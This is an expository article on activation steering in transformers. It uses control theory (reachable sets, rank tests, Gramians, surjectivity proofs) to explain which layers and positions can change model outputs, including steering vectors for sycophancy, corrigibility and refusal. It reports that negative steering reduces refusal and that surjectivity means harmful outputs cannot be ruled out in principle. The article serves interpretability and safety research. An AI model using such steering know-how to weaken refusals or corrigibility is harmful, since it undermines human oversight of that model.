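# Which behaviors of a neural network can be reached from a given intervention point

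## Layers, positions and the places where a model can be altered

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The computation runs through a fixed series of layers. Anyone who has the model's files can pause the computation at a given layer, change the numbers there, and let it continue. Researchers do this to learn how a model works and to change what it writes, for example to make it flatter its user less or refuse dangerous requests more often. The intervention point is the combination of layer, position in the text and component where they make the change.

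The main question about intervention points is whether the choice of point limits which behaviors a researcher can change. A behavior that can be changed from the tenth layer might be impossible to change from the thirtieth, or it might only require a stronger intervention. Control theory, the mathematics of using inputs to drive a system toward a target, provides terms for this question. The most important is the reachable set, which contains every state or output that some allowed intervention can produce from a given starting point.

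An experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, a 32-layer conversational model from Meta, shows why the layer might matter. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed a vector at layer 13 that pushes the model's answers toward a chosen trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They then added the same vector at other layers. It still worked, and worked better at some earlier layers than at layer 13, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

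They suggest that by layer 17 the model has already used the relevant information, so changing it there is too late. Another possible explanation is that activations generally grow from layer to layer, so adding a vector of constant length changes them proportionally less in later layers. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this growth could skew their comparison of layers. But steady growth would more naturally produce a gradual decline than a sudden drop, so it is probably not the full explanation.

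A second case separates the vector from the place where it goes in. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, had Gemma-3-12B, a 48-layer model from Google, decide on mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or of White Americans. Approval rates came out the same. Inside the model, the average difference between the two groups grew with depth almost to the end, yet adding that difference at the late layers barely moved the decisions. When the researchers took the difference vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24 instead, they could reverse nearly all of the approvals they tested. The late vectors therefore carried something that mattered to the decision, and the late layers were a poor place to insert it. (The late vectors are also longer than layer 24's own, so some of their force may come from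 size.)

Steering sometimes works better at a late layer than at a middle one. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to change the answer "London" to "Paris" in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Steering at the middle layer had no effect, but steering at layer 22 succeeded. This test differs from the Llama one because Billa computed a separate vector for each layer.

### The parts of a transformer

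All of these models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (about 256,000 tokens in Gemma-2-2B). Each token occupies one position. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector of 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B.

This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The layers, or blocks, then revise it one after another. Each block reads the stream and adds its own result to it:

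$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{block}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream after block $\ell$. Each block adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so a vector inserted at layer 10 is still a term in the sum at layer 30 unless a block in between cancels it.

Within a block there are two steps. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, write them as

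$$a = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h' = a + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(a))$$

Attention (Attn) is the only step that moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over only that position and earlier ones, then adds in a weighted mixture of information from them. The second step, a small feed-forward network (MLP), works on each position separately.

Normalization (Norm) rescales the vector to a standard size before each step uses it, while the stream itself keeps its full length. The size of a change therefore matters only relative to the length of the stream. Adding a vector of length 5 to a stream of length 50 turns the stream by the same angle as adding a vector of length 1, in the same direction, to a stream of length 10.

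After the last block, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get the next-token probabilities. The prediction of what follows the text uses only the stream at the final position, so any information from earlier tokens that affects it must first reach that position through attention.

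### Kinds of intervention

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) sorts the ways of controlling a trained model by what they act on: the weights, the decoding (the rule that picks a token from the probabilities), the prompt, the token embeddings, or the activations (the vectors the model computes as it runs).

Changing the prompt is the only intervention open to every user. It replaces tokens and so changes the embeddings, but it can only insert vectors that belong to tokens in the vocabulary. A variant, the soft prompt, removes that restriction by using arbitrary vectors in place of token embeddings.

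Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream during inference, without changing the weights. The researcher chooses the layer, the positions and the strength.

Patching replaces an activation with one from another run or another layer. For example, one can run the model on "Paris is in" and on "Rome is in", copy the layer 12 vector from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer switches from France to Italy. The copied vector is one the model computed itself, while a steered activation may not be. Patching can also target a single component, such as the output of one attention step before it is added to the residual stream. Ablation is cruder and overwrites an activation with zeros.

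Editing weights changes the network itself and affects the activations in any particular run only indirectly. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on examples, while targeted editing alters a few chosen matrices. The change applies at every position of every prompt until someone undoes it.

### How a steering vector is made

The usual recipe is a difference of mean activations. Panickssery and colleagues used two-choice questions, among them one that asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak with more slang and less formality. Answer A consents and answer B does not. The trait in question is corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction from the people who run the system, and A is the corrigible answer. They ran the model on the question with A appended and again with B appended, recorded the residual stream at the answer letter in both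 runs, and subtracted. The steering vector is the average over the whole set of questions $\mathcal{D}$:

$$v_{\ell} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \big[\, h_{\ell}(p, c^+) - h_{\ell}(p, c^-) \,\big]$$

In this formula, $p$ is the question, $c^+$ is the answer that shows the trait, and $c^-$ is the answer that shows its opposite. Both runs use the same question, so its subject matter cancels in the subtraction. The answer letters cancel only if the answer showing the trait is labeled A about as often as B. At inference, the researcher adds $\alpha v_{\ell}$ to the stream. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes toward the opposite trait.

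A single pair of prompts can be enough to find a direction that changes a model's output. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love", added the difference to GPT-2-XL's activations, and the model continued a hateful opening with a declaration of love. Averaging over hundreds of pairs mainly removes noise. The contrast can also come from written reflections instead of answer letters. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model reflect on each of 720 conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They discarded the reflections that did not fit their role and averaged the difference between the rest to get a direction for "sounding like a user".

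A steering vector's effect on a model's answers depends on its direction, not just its size, at least on questions of the same type as those used to build it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this at 109 steering settings across four models. The real vectors moved the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 on average. Random vectors of the same length moved it by almost nothing, and so did vectors that Raj built from the same examples after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels.

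Strengths are harder to compare than directions. Because the stream's length grows with depth, $\alpha = 1$ has a different relative strength at layer 5 than at layer 25. Raj also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the stream at that layer. Without this ratio, researchers can mistake a weak intervention for an unresponsive layer.

### What a change at one layer and position can affect

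Write $h(\ell, t)$ for the residual stream at position $t$ after block $\ell$. To compute $h(\ell+1, s)$, block $\ell+1$ uses the values $h(\ell, 1)$ up to $h(\ell, s)$ and nothing else. Suppose a researcher alters $h(\ell, t)$ alone. At the next layer the altered value is an input only for positions $s \geq t$, so only those can differ. The same argument applies again at the layer after that, and so on up to the top. In one forward pass, then, a change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ can affect

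- higher layers at the same position, and
- higher layers at later positions, through attention.

It cannot affect any other value at layer $\ell$ or below, nor anything at an earlier position.

Take the three tokens "Paris", "is", "in" and a model with four layers, and alter the stream at layer 2 above "is".

| | Position 1: "Paris" | Position 2: "is" | Position 3: "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | same | can change | can change |
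| Layer 3 | same | can change | can change |
| Layer 2 | same | altered here | same |
| Layer 1 | same | same | same |

The model computes its prediction from layer 4 at position 3. A change to layer 2 above "is" can get there through attention in block 3, which carries it to position 3 before block 4 processes it further, or it can pass to layer 3 at position 2 and cross to position 3 in block 4. If the researcher had altered layer 3 above "is" instead, only the crossing in block 4 would be possible. A change to layer 4 above "is" cannot affect the prediction, because no later block can carry it to position 3. A change to layer 4 above "in" feeds directly into the logits without passing through another block. In general, with $L$ layers and $T$ tokens, a single change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ can spread to $(L-\ell)(T-t+1)$ other cells. That is four cells in this example, nine for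 a change at layer 1 above "Paris", and none for a change at the top layer.

The other interventions can be located on the same grid. A new token at position $t$ changes the embedding below layer 1, which can change every layer at that position and later ones. An edit to the weights of block 2 can change layers 2, 3 and 4 at all three positions.

This rule follows from how the layers are connected, but an experiment can check that the software implements it correctly. Zhao (2026), in *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, injected a vector at layer 12 of a small 24-layer model and compared the attention weights with those of an untouched run. The weights were bit-for-bit identical at layers 3, 7 and 11 and differed slightly at layers 15, 19 and 23. The same injection at layer 0 changed the weights at all six layers. Layer numbers can be confusing because some researchers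 add the vector to a layer's output and others to its input. Adding a vector to the input of layer 13 is the same as adding it to the output of layer 12.

Altering one position can change later positions, but it has little effect if attention puts almost no weight on the altered position. *Line of Sight* (2025) studied a model that takes in both images and text, with the image occupying its own token positions. Steering at the image positions grew less effective with depth. Setting the residual stream to zero at all of them was catastrophic in the early layers but made almost no difference to the coherence of the output after layer 12, apparently because later positions had already received the necessary information from the image.

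A change at the final position stays in its own column, because no other position comes after it in the pass. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) follows the last token's state from block to block while holding all other positions fixed, which is called a frozen context. This loses no accuracy within one forward pass, since a change at the last position could not have affected the others, but it becomes a simplification once the model generates more text.

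An alteration affects the layers below it only by changing which token the model writes. Suppose the unaltered model would continue "Paris is in" with "France", and the altered one picks "Texas". "Texas" becomes the fourth token, so the fourth column differs from the embedding up. If the altered model still picks "France", layers 1 and 2 of that column are unchanged, but layers 3 and 4 may still differ because their attention steps can read from the altered column above "is".

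*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) found that a change at layer 16 remained visible at layers 20 through 31 in the same step, but little of it carried over to layer 16 in the next step. It concludes that steering has to be repeated as the model generates. Little carries over because layer 16 at a new position takes its input from layer 15 and below, which an earlier injection at layer 16 can alter only by changing a token.

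Most steering studies repeat the intervention, in different ways. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector at every position after the prompt, while Jeong and colleagues add theirs at every position, including those in the prompt. Skifstad and colleagues intervene only at the final position but in all layers, and apply a new correction for each generated token. "Steering at layer 13" can therefore mean intervening at several hundred points in one reply.

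### Three meanings of "behavior"

Studies that ask whether a layer can change a model's behavior measure at least three different things.

In the narrowest sense, behavior is the next-token distribution, the full list of probabilities after one forward pass. At this level, Billa measures how much steering raises the probability of one target token. The rule about layers and positions applies directly to this distribution.

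Behavior can also be a score on multiple-choice questions. Raj takes the logits of the two permitted answers, $z^+$ for the one that shows the trait and $z^-$ for the other, and computes

$$\pi = \frac{e^{z^+}}{e^{z^+} + e^{z^-}}$$

before averaging over questions. The score ignores every other token. If the two answers have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, $\pi$ is two thirds. If a violent intervention cuts them to 0.02 and 0.01, $\pi$ is still two thirds, although the model would now almost always write something else. Tripathy and Buckmann likewise block every token except the letters for approval and denial.

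The broadest meaning is the character of a long generated text. Jeong and colleagues asked a model to write a user's request for help with flat-pack furniture. Without steering, it wrote a tidy sentence about manuals, parts and tools. Steered toward the user direction, it wrote a brief, casual plea for guidance. A second model graded such requests from 1 to 5 for user-likeness, and the average rose from 1.51 without steering to 3.76 with it. Such grades depend on the grader. Zhao found that simple keyword rules agreed with a model judge hardly better than chance, and retracted two conclusions based on those rules.

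Steering that works on two-choice questions may not work when a model writes freely. Raj chose steering strengths by their effect on two-choice questions, subject to a limit on damage to other abilities, and then had a judge score the models' free writing from 0 to 4. Sycophancy shifted as intended, scoring 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive. Negative steering reduced refusal, but positive steering did not increase it. Steering in either direction raised the score for hallucination, the invention of facts, from 1.86 to about 2.08. In 12 of the 288 sets of replies, at least one reply never ended, a failure that two-choice questions could not have revealed.

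## Reachable sets and controllability, with a small worked example

A steering vector can fail at a given layer either because no vector there could produce the behavior, or because another vector could but the researcher chose the wrong direction or too small a size. Control theory has separate tests for these two cases. Engineers developed it for machines and circuits, and *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers now apply it to prompts, weights and activations.

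### State, input and output

The state of a system is what one must know about it now to compute what it will do next. The control input is what an operator applies to the system at each step, and the output is the quantity the operator wants to influence.

In a transformer, depth can play the part of time. The state is the residual stream at the final position, each block moves it forward one step, and the control input is whatever the researcher adds. Skifstad and colleagues set up their steering method this way. Write $g_\ell(h) = h + \mathrm{block}_\ell(h)$ for the whole effect of block $\ell$, with every other position frozen. Then

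$$h_\ell = g_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + u_\ell$$

where $u_\ell$ is the vector added after block $\ell$. The output $y$ can be the full list of logits or something smaller, such as the difference between the logits of two answers.

Controllability analysis can treat tokens, rather than layers, as the steps in time. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) does this for Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running memory from one token to the next. The input is the text, and controllability concerns how far the text can shape the memory. This kind of controllability has no bearing on which layer to intervene on.

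A system is controllable if the reachable set contains every target, whatever the starting point. (Some textbooks call this property reachability and use "controllability" for the ability to bring any state to zero. The two can differ: a block that outputs zero whatever enters it brings every state to zero without help, yet nothing upstream of it can reach any other state.)

Output controllability requires only that the operator can produce every output. Sato (2025), in *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*, describes it as the weaker property because it does not require control over parts of the state that don't affect the output. It still fails if the output is too large. For example, no setting of the 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream can produce some of the possible lists of 256,000 logits. Researchers studying control of a language model therefore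 need a smaller target, such as the probability of one token.

### Replacing each block with a matrix

Blocks are nonlinear, but for small changes a matrix approximates each one well. Call this matrix $A_\ell$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th number after the block per unit of change in the $j$-th number before it. If $\delta h$ is the difference between the altered run and the original one, then approximately

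$$\delta h_\ell = A_\ell\,\delta h_{\ell-1} + B_\ell u_\ell, \qquad \delta y = C\,\delta h_L$$

The columns of $B_\ell$ are the directions in which the researcher can push, and $C$ converts a change in the last state into a change in the output. Skifstad and colleagues allow a push in any direction, so their $B_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Nettasinghe and Joseph allow one fixed direction per layer, so their $B_\ell$ has a single column. Their output is a single number, so one layer with a nonzero effect on that number is enough for output controllability.

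Applying the equation repeatedly gives the total effect of all the pushes:

$$\delta y = C\,\big(B_L u_L + A_L B_{L-1}u_{L-1} + A_L A_{L-1}B_{L-2}u_{L-2} + \cdots\big)$$

Each push passes through the matrices of all later blocks. Let $R$ be the matrix formed by placing $B_L$, $A_L B_{L-1}$, $A_L A_{L-1} B_{L-2}$ and so on side by side. The reachable changes in the state are exactly the linear combinations of the columns of $R$. If the state has $n$ numbers, the system is controllable when $R$ has rank $n$, meaning that $n$ of its columns are linearly independent. The system is output controllable when the rank of $CR$ equals the number of outputs.

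Stanford's *Controllability and state transfer* (2003) gives a mechanical example of a system that fails this test. Two equal masses are joined by a spring and a damper, and the only control is the tension between them. The state has four numbers, two positions and two velocities, but the rank is two. The operator can move the masses together or apart, but no sequence of tensions, however strong, can shift their center of mass.

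Textbooks usually treat the case where $A$ and $B$ are the same at every step. $R$ then becomes $[B,\ AB,\ A^2B,\ \ldots]$, and *Reachability of DT LTI Systems*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, proves that steps beyond the $n$-th add nothing to the reachable set. This result does not apply to a transformer, because its blocks differ from one another. We therefore need the version with a different matrix at each step, which McGill's *Linear Discrete-Time Systems; Reachability and Controllability* works out.

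The rank test also assumes that a researcher can intervene at every layer. If they can add any vector after the last block, $R$ contains the identity matrix and the test passes automatically. Steering at a single layer $\ell$ requires a stricter test, which uses only the rank of $C A_L \cdots A_{\ell+1} B_\ell$. Because the rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any of its factors, a single block that maps some direction to zero limits the rank for every intervention point upstream of it.

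### A model with two numbers

Suppose the state has only two numbers, the output is the state itself, and every block multiplies the state by

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each block adds the second number to the first, then shrinks the second to a tenth of its value. In a residual stream, the block reads the second number, adds a copy of it to the first slot, and subtracts nine tenths of it from the second.

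Suppose the researcher adds the vector $(0, 1)$. Adding it after the last block shifts the output by $(0, 1)$. Adding it one block earlier shifts the output by $A(0,1) = (1, 0.1)$, and two blocks earlier by $A(1, 0.1) = (1.1, 0.01)$. The vector therefore changes only the second output coordinate when added after the last block, but mainly the first when added one or two blocks earlier.

Now let the researcher choose the direction freely and aim for an output shift of $(0, 1)$. The required push comes from running the blocks backward:

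| Where the push enters | Effect of adding (0, 1) | Push needed to shift the output by (0, 1) | Size of that push |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the last block | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| One block earlier | (1, 0.1) | (−10, 10) | about 14 |
| Two blocks earlier | (1.1, 0.01) | (−110, 100) | about 149 |

In the second row, the block adds the two numbers to get $-10 + 10 = 0$ for the first, and shrinks the second from 10 to 1. Most of the effort goes into offsetting what the block does. The push needs a second number of 10 for it to come out as 1, and a first number of $-10$ to cancel the 10 that the block adds to it.

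The size of the push needed depends on the target as well as the layer. An output shift of $(1, 0)$ takes a push of size 1 from any layer, because $A$ leaves that direction unchanged. A researcher who tested only that shift would wrongly conclude that the choice of layer makes no difference.

If we replace 0.1 with 0, the block sets the second number to zero for every input. No upstream push can then shift the output by $(0, 1)$; only an injection after the last block can. The two-step matrix $R = [b, Ab]$, with $b = (0,1)$ and now $Ab = (1, 0)$, still has full rank because it includes that injection. The standard rank test therefore passes even though upstream injections can change only the first number of the output.

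With 0.001 in place of 0.1, the shift is possible from one block upstream, but it takes a push of about 1,414. In a real network, a push of that relative size would take the state far outside the region where the matrix describes the block. The difference between 0 and 0.001 matters for what is possible in principle, but a researcher with a limited budget would fail in both cases. (Whether real transformer blocks ever lose states completely is a separate question, and the matrix example cannot settle it.)

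### Gramians

The rank test gives a yes or a no. Gramians, which are matrices built from the same ingredients, measure how easy or hard each direction is. Write $M_\ell = A_L \cdots A_{\ell+1}B_\ell$ for the effect on the last state of a push after block $\ell$. The controllability Gramian is the sum over all the layers where the researcher can push:

$$W_c = \sum_\ell M_\ell M_\ell^\top$$

The energy of an intervention is the sum of the squared sizes of its pushes. When $W_c$ is invertible, the least energy that produces a change $\delta$ in the last state is $\delta^\top W_c^{-1}\delta$. The changes that require at most one unit of energy fill an ellipsoid, and Stanford's *Controllability and Observability* (2001) calls the directions of its long axes strongly controllable and those of its short axes weakly controllable.

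In the two-number model with free pushes one block before the end, the Gramian and its inverse are

$$W_c = AA^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_c^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -10 \\ -10 & 200 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom right entry of the inverse gives an energy of 200 for the shift $(0, 1)$, and the square root of that energy is about 14, the value in the table. The shifts reachable with pushes of size 1 or less fill an ellipse that extends 1.42 from its center along the long axis and 0.07 along the short one. Pushes applied after the last block reach a circle of radius 1. Pushes applied two blocks before that point reach an ellipse that is almost a line, extending 1.49 along the long axis and 0.007 along the short one.

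Pushing at several layers can reduce the energy needed. Suppose the researcher can add only multiples of $(0, 1)$ and wants the shift $(1, 0)$. No single layer in the table can produce it exactly, but the last two injection points together can. The researcher adds the vector at full strength one block before the end, then removes the leftover 0.1 after the last block, for a total energy of 1.01. Using the third injection point too lowers the minimum energy to about 0.46. Extra injection points never raise the minimum, because the researcher can always leave them unused.

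The observability Gramian works in the other direction. It measures how large an effect a change in the state has on the output. Textbooks sum this effect over every step at which someone reads the output. A transformer's prediction comes only at the end of the pass, so one term remains:

$$W_o(\ell) = (C A_L \cdots A_{\ell+1})^\top (C A_L \cdots A_{\ell+1})$$

For a change $\delta$ at layer $\ell$, the value $\delta^\top W_o(\ell)\,\delta$ is the squared size of the output change. One block before the end of the two-number model, the changes $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have the same length. The first shifts the output by $(2, 0.1)$ and the second by $(0, -0.1)$, which is about a twentieth as large. Steering vectors of equal length at the same layer can therefore produce output changes of very different sizes.

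The observability Gramian at layer $\ell$ is more useful to someone who can write directly into that layer, because it shows how each possible vector would affect the output. The controllability Gramian of the state at layer $\ell$ matters to someone who acts further upstream, for example through the input, and has to get the state there first. The product of the two Gramians combines both stages. *Observability*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, includes an exercise to prove that the product's largest eigenvalue is the greatest output energy that one unit of earlier input energy can cause. The square roots of the eigenvalues are the Hankel singular values.

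These results hold for the matrices, but only approximately for the network they came from. *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs* (Islam and Bhadani, 2026) explains the difference for networks that treat depth as continuous time. A full-rank Gramian proves that the linearized system is controllable, but for the nonlinear network it indicates only that an operator can move the state in every direction near the run used for the linearization. Distant states may lie beyond unstable regions that the matrices do not represent.

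A smooth-depth approximation of a transformer, which treats depth as continuous time, would also rule out the case with 0 in the example by assumption, whether or not the actual blocks do. Dahleh and colleagues point out that the matrix that carries a continuous-time linear system from one moment to another is always invertible. Such a system can shrink a direction by any factor but can never reduce it to zero.

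### Gramians of two small networks

*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) applies these tools to two ordinary feed-forward networks, each with two hidden layers. The first has one input, two neurons per hidden layer, and one output. The second has two inputs, three neurons per hidden layer, and two outputs. The state is the list of all hidden activations, and the control enters only at the network's input. Moon linearizes each network around a chosen input and computes $B$, the sensitivity of every neuron to the input, and $C$, the direct sensitivity of the output to every neuron. The Gramians are then $BB^\top$ and $C^\top C$.

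The diagonal entries give a score for each neuron. In the smaller network, at an input of 0.5, the controllability scores are 0.548 and 0.056 in the first layer and 0.215 and 0.005 in the second. The second neuron in the second layer barely responds to the input, but its observability score is 0.192, so the output would respond if something else moved it. An intervention on the activations could use that neuron in a way that small changes to the input could not.

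Both first-layer neurons have observability scores of zero because Moon's definition of $C$ counts only direct connections to the output. The first layer affects the output through the second layer. Calculating the scores along that path with Moon's weights and sensitivities gives roughly 0.07 and 0.14. The zeros are therefore not evidence that early layers are poor intervention points.

In this setup, the Hankel singular values equal the singular values of $CB$, which is the sensitivity of the output to the input. For the smaller network, the only nonzero one is 0.288, the slope of the output at that input. Information about individual hidden layers is in the associated directions, not the singular values, and Moon uses these directions to rank neurons by importance.

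Moon then moved the larger network from an input of $(0.3, -0.2)$ to $(-2, -2)$. This network uses GELU, an activation function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. At the new input many neurons are in or near the flat part of the function, where they are saturated: a change in what enters them hardly changes what comes out. Controllability fell for every neuron, and the largest Hankel singular value fell too. (The values Moon prints for the saturated input do not follow from the printed weights, so the size of the drop is unreliable. Recomputing the controllability scores from those weights also gives a fall for all six neurons.)

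Moon's two networks, with ten hidden neurons between them, can show that controllability depends on the input as well as the weights. A layer that responds well on one prompt might respond poorly on another, and a Gramian from a single prompt would miss this. The networks cannot show how often saturation occurs in a language model or how much it reduces control there. They also lack a residual connection, so saturation blocks the path through them. In a transformer, saturation mostly removes one of two paths. A completely saturated MLP contributes nothing to $A_\ell$, but a change in the stream still passes the MLP unaltered because the MLP adds its output to the stream instead of replacing it.

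### Does a later layer always reach at least as much?

In the two-number model, free pushes after the last block could produce everything that earlier pushes could, and with 0 in the matrix they could produce more. The same holds for a real transformer under certain conditions. The argument below uses only the definitions and is not taken from the works cited here.

Suppose a researcher can replace the whole residual stream at the final position with any vector, at one layer of their choice, and cares only about the next token. Following *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, let $F_\ell$ be the computation that remains from that position at layer $\ell$ up to the logits, with everything else held fixed. The remaining computation from layer $\ell$ consists of block $\ell+1$ followed by the remaining computation from layer $\ell+1$:

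$$F_\ell(z) = F_{\ell+1}\big(g_{\ell+1}(z)\big)$$

So whatever logits the vector $z$ produces at layer $\ell$, the vector $g_{\ell+1}(z)$ produces the same logits at layer $\ell+1$. Writing $\mathcal{R}_\ell$ for the set of logits reachable from layer $\ell$,

$$\mathcal{R}_\ell \subseteq \mathcal{R}_{\ell+1}$$

The reachable sets are nested, and the last layer has the largest. If we alter layer 10 at the final position, record the resulting vector at layer 11, and patch it into layer 11 at the same position in an unmodified run, the two runs will make identical predictions. Any prediction reachable from layer 10 is therefore also reachable from layer 11.

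In the textbook setting, reachable sets grow with time because the controller can act at every step. Here the researcher intervenes only once, and the blocks that follow run without control. Each block can preserve all the options or lose some, but it cannot create new ones. The two sets are equal if $g_{\ell+1}$ is surjective, meaning that the block can output every possible vector. They can also be equal if it is not surjective, provided that the vectors it cannot output lead to no new logits.

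The nesting is consistent with the experiments in which a vector worked at a middle layer and failed at a late one, because those experiments added a fixed vector. A fixed direction gives each layer only a line of possible states, one for each strength. Block $\ell+1$ bends the line from layer $\ell$ into a curve, which need not coincide with the line available at layer $\ell+1$. In the two-number model, adding multiples of $(0, 1)$ one block before the end produces only multiples of $(1, 0.1)$, while adding them after the last block produces only multiples of $(0, 1)$. These two sets share only zero. Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector stopped working around layer 17 of Llama 2, which showed a limit of that vector at those layers, but other vectors there might still have worked.

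Limiting the size of a push breaks the nesting, even when the push can point in any direction. With pushes of at most size 1, the researcher can shift the output of the two-number model by $(1.1, 0.01)$ from two blocks before the end, but not after the last block, because the shift itself is longer than 1. The shift $(0, 1)$ is possible after the last block, but from two blocks before the end it would take a push much larger than 1. Blocks amplify some directions and shrink others, so with a size limit, each of two layers may reach outputs that the other cannot. How much a real model amplifies a change from each layer has to be measured.

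Another exception arises when the altered position is not the last. Attention must carry the change to the final position, which is no longer possible at the top layer, so an intervention at an earlier layer can reach more behaviors than one at a later layer. If the researcher can set all positions at once, the original argument applies again, with the activations at every position in the layer as the state.

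Longer text raises a similar difficulty. Suppose one run is altered at layer 10 and another is given the matching vector at layer 11, both at the final position, and both runs produce the same next token. When the model processes that token, block 11 reads layer 10 at the earlier position, which is altered in the first run but not in the second, so the continuations may differ from the second token onward. A researcher working at layer 11 can restore the match by setting the stream at every new position to its value in the first run. A fixed steering vector cannot do this because each token requires a different vector.

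## Whether any output can be produced from any layer in principle

The nested reachable sets are all equal if every block is surjective, meaning that it can output any vector. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that the blocks of GPT-style transformers have this property. They were interested in safety, because if every output can be produced by some input, training cannot completely rule out the harmful ones. Their theorems also imply that, in these transformers, the depth of an intervention does not limit which outputs it can produce in principle.

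### Why a block can output every vector

Each half of a block, attention or MLP, has the same form, with $f$ standing for its own computation:

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$

A block with pre-layer normalization and a residual connection computes $g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where $\mathrm{LN}$ is layer normalization and $f$ is the function the block applies to the normalized input. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that $g$ is surjective whenever $f$ is continuous, which means that every vector is a possible output, whatever the values of the weights. For example, if the weights are all zero, $g$ returns $x$, so any vector can be produced by using it as the input.

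The reason is easiest to see when $x$ is a single number. Suppose $f$ always adds something between −5 and 5. Then $g(100)$ is at least 95 and $g(-100)$ is at most −95. Because $g$ is continuous, it also takes every value in between. The same argument with numbers larger than 100 covers the remaining targets.

With thousands of numbers, the proof needs a fixed-point theorem:

1. Normalization only produces vectors up to a certain length. A continuous function on a region of limited size has limited output, so there is some length $m$ that the added vector never exceeds.
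2. Pick any target $y$. An input $x$ produces it exactly when $x = y - f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$. Call the right-hand side $F(x)$. We now need a point that $F$ leaves where it is.
3. $F(x)$ is never longer than $\lVert y\rVert + m$. So $F$ maps the ball of that radius into itself.
4. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point in place. That point is an input for which $g(x) = y$.

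The proof requires only that the added vector is continuous in $x$ and bounded in length, so it also covers RMS normalization, which many recent models use, and designs that normalize the vector a step adds rather than its input.

It does not cover post-layer normalization, the older design that normalizes the stream after the addition. The output of such a step always has the normalized form, so the step cannot produce most vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab show that, for one class of MLPs, the step can almost always produce every vector of that form, but they leave stacks of these steps to future work.

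### Where normalization is undefined

Layer normalization subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If all the entries are equal, the result is zero divided by zero. Software avoids this by adding a small constant, $\varepsilon$, to the denominator. Jiang and Haghtalab leave $\varepsilon$ out of their formula and state in a footnote that this does not change the proofs.

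The proof needs $\varepsilon$ because without it normalization jumps at the points where it is undefined, so $F$ is not continuous and Brouwer's theorem does not apply. A one-number example, which is not from the paper, shows that the result can then be false. Let $\mathrm{Norm}(x) = x/|x|$, which is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and let $f$ return its input unchanged. Then $g(x)$ is $x+1$ for positive $x$ and $x-1$ for negative $x$, so no input gives 0.5.

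Adding the constant $\varepsilon$ lets the normalization produce the values between −1 and 1 that it would otherwise skip. With $\mathrm{Norm}(x) = x/\sqrt{x^2+\varepsilon}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, an input of about 0.0018 gives 0.5. Jiang and Haghtalab also remark that their proof works for any continuous normalization with bounded output, and the version in real models meets both conditions.

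### Attention and MLPs on their own

Neither half of a block has the same guarantee without the normalization and the residual connection. Jiang and Haghtalab call a design "almost always surjective" if the weights that break surjectivity have zero volume among all possible weights, so that training would practically never arrive at them. The definition also allows a zero-volume set of missed outputs. Two-layer MLPs and softmax attention do not meet this definition.

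Some MLPs cannot produce every output. The ReLU activation turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. If all the weights from the hidden neurons to the first output number are positive, that output can never fall below its bias, the constant added at the end. Such weights fill a region of positive volume in weight space, so they are not a rare exception. With GELU, the same weights also put a lower limit on the output, because GELU has a minimum value.

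A counterexample for attention uses two positions, where the output at the second is a weighted average of vectors from both. For some choices of the layer's parameters, lengthening the second position's vector reduces the attention it receives faster than the vector grows. The output at the second position is therefore bounded whenever the output at the first is, so the layer cannot produce every pair of outputs.

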